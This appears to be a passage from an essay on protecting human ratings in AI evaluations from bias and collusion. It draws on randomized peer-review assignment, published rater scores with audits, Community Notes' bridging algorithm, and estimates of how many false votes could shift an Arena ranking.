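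The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. A second inspector can also measure the true value of emissions, which isn't possible for the quality of an essay. The same arrangement still seems feasible for AI evaluations with checkable answers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the graders and recheck a sample of their work.

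### Random assignment

Scientific conferences have studied random assignment as a defence against collusion. Reviewers usually say which papers they want to review, which helps conferences match papers with experts but also helps dishonest reviewers get their friends' papers. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes researchers who secretly arranged to review one another's papers and gave them high scores.

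Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, developed a method that matches reviewers to papers as well as possible while capping the chance that any reviewer gets a particular paper. On data from past conferences, a 50% cap kept more than 90% of the expertise of the best possible matching, as measured by a similarity score between papers and reviewers. Under that cap, if a colluding group needs two particular reviewers on the same paper and the draws are independent, its chance of success is at most 25%.

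A similarity score is a rough measure of expertise, but Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues found that randomising reviewer assignments reduced review quality only slightly at two real events (*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, 2023).

In AI evaluations, the drawbacks of random assignment and caps depend on how many people are qualified. A developer with 200 accountants can assign rating work to them at random and lose almost nothing. A developer with ten linguists who speak Kanuri has few raters to choose from, and a stricter cap would bring in people who cannot read the sentences. Random assignment also does not help if the developer has filled the whole pool with friendly raters.

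### Published scores and audits

Publishing individual ratings lets outsiders look for bias that an average hides. After the Llama 4 episode, Arena released comparisons, so anyone could see what voters had rewarded. Huang and colleagues also needed individual votes to find the two that decided first place.

In skating, hiding the judges' identities did not measurably reduce bias, but publishing raters' names can expose them to pressure. A developer could instead publish each rater's scores under a permanent code. Outsiders could then check whether rater 17 always favours one company without learning who rater 17 is. The code would not protect raters from the developer, who knows their names and decides whom to hire again, so an independent body should hold the list matching codes to names.

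Audits are better at detecting biased raters when each rater judges many items. Suppose honest raters choose a company's model half the time, and a biased one chooses it 80% of the time. A test that wrongly flags about 1% of honest raters will catch the biased rater 38% of the time after ten comparisons, but about 99% of the time after 50.

Comparing a rater with the other raters fails if most of them are biased, as does Dawid and Skene's method. Auditors should therefore also use items with known answers, much as the inspectors in Gujarat repeated measurements.

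### Support from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, takes a different approach. Users write notes that correct or explain a post, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, the feature's earlier name. The software predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

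$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is the user's leniency. The product $f_u f_n$ is high when the user and the note have similar viewpoints, which the software learns from past ratings without political labels. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint, and the basic rule publishes a note if $i_n$ reaches 0.40. When fitting the equation, the software penalises large values of $i_n$ more heavily than large viewpoint terms, so it credits a note with general helpfulness only when a shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings.

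Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. The large camp rates note A 0.9 on average and the small camp rates it 0.1, while both rate note B 0.7. Note A has the higher plain average, 0.74 to 0.70. If the two camps have opposite viewpoints of equal strength, the viewpoint term accounts for the 0.4 by which A's ratings differ from their midpoint, leaving 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B (before subtracting the overall average and applying the penalties). Recruiting more of A's supporters would raise its plain average but not its score under this method.

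The published notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 notes on that subject and judged more than 97% of them entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes were never published. Many of those may have been poor, though a correct note can also go unpublished because one camp dislikes it.

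This requirement also lets a minority of raters block helpful notes. In simulations, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found that 5% to 20% of raters acting together could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The method also cannot remove a bias that both camps share, such as a preference for confident answers.

A developer could use a similar rule for a chatbot's answers to political questions, where a one-sided panel is a real risk. The rule would be less useful for checking a drug dose, because a dose can be correct without the support of people who dislike it.

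### A million voters or three experts

Whether a large open panel is harder to capture than a small one depends on how close the result is. In September 2026 the second-placed model on Arena had about 72,000 votes and trailed by two points. If it won about half its comparisons, roughly 400 extra votes in its favour would have closed the gap. Raising a model's win rate from 50% to 67% would take far more, about 13,600 false votes added to 27,200 honest ones. On a panel of three experts who each judge every item, one expert who always chose that model would have the same effect.

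In Huang and colleagues' study, MT-bench, an expert-judged test of 80 carefully designed questions, looks much more robust than Arena. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top model. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that those votes came from only 58 people, mostly graduate students. That is about 58 votes each, so 92 votes are less than two people's work. The 92 most influential votes were probably spread over many people, and two dishonest raters could not have controlled exactly those. Still, the number of votes needed to change a result can be much larger than the number of people. MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have differed more in quality than Arena's leaders.

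A biased expert is easier to detect than a biased visitor, because experts judge more items and the organiser knows who they are. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest raters would flag about one person in an honest panel of 100, and the organiser could ask that person to explain their scores. Among a million honest visitors, it would flag about 10,000, too many to interview. But the organiser of an expert panel may have an interest in the result, and outsiders can't check unpublished ratings for bias.

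Anyone can vote on Arena, so its operator must keep out false voters while treating honest ones fairly. False voters are unlikely to get onto a developer's expert panel, but the developer chooses its members. Drawing graders at random from a large pool reduces the influence of any one of them. If 30 graders share the work equally and one always favours the developer's model, its win rate rises from 50% to only about 52%. If the developer fills the pool with graders chosen for their taste, a random draw will not help, and someone else needs to choose the pool.
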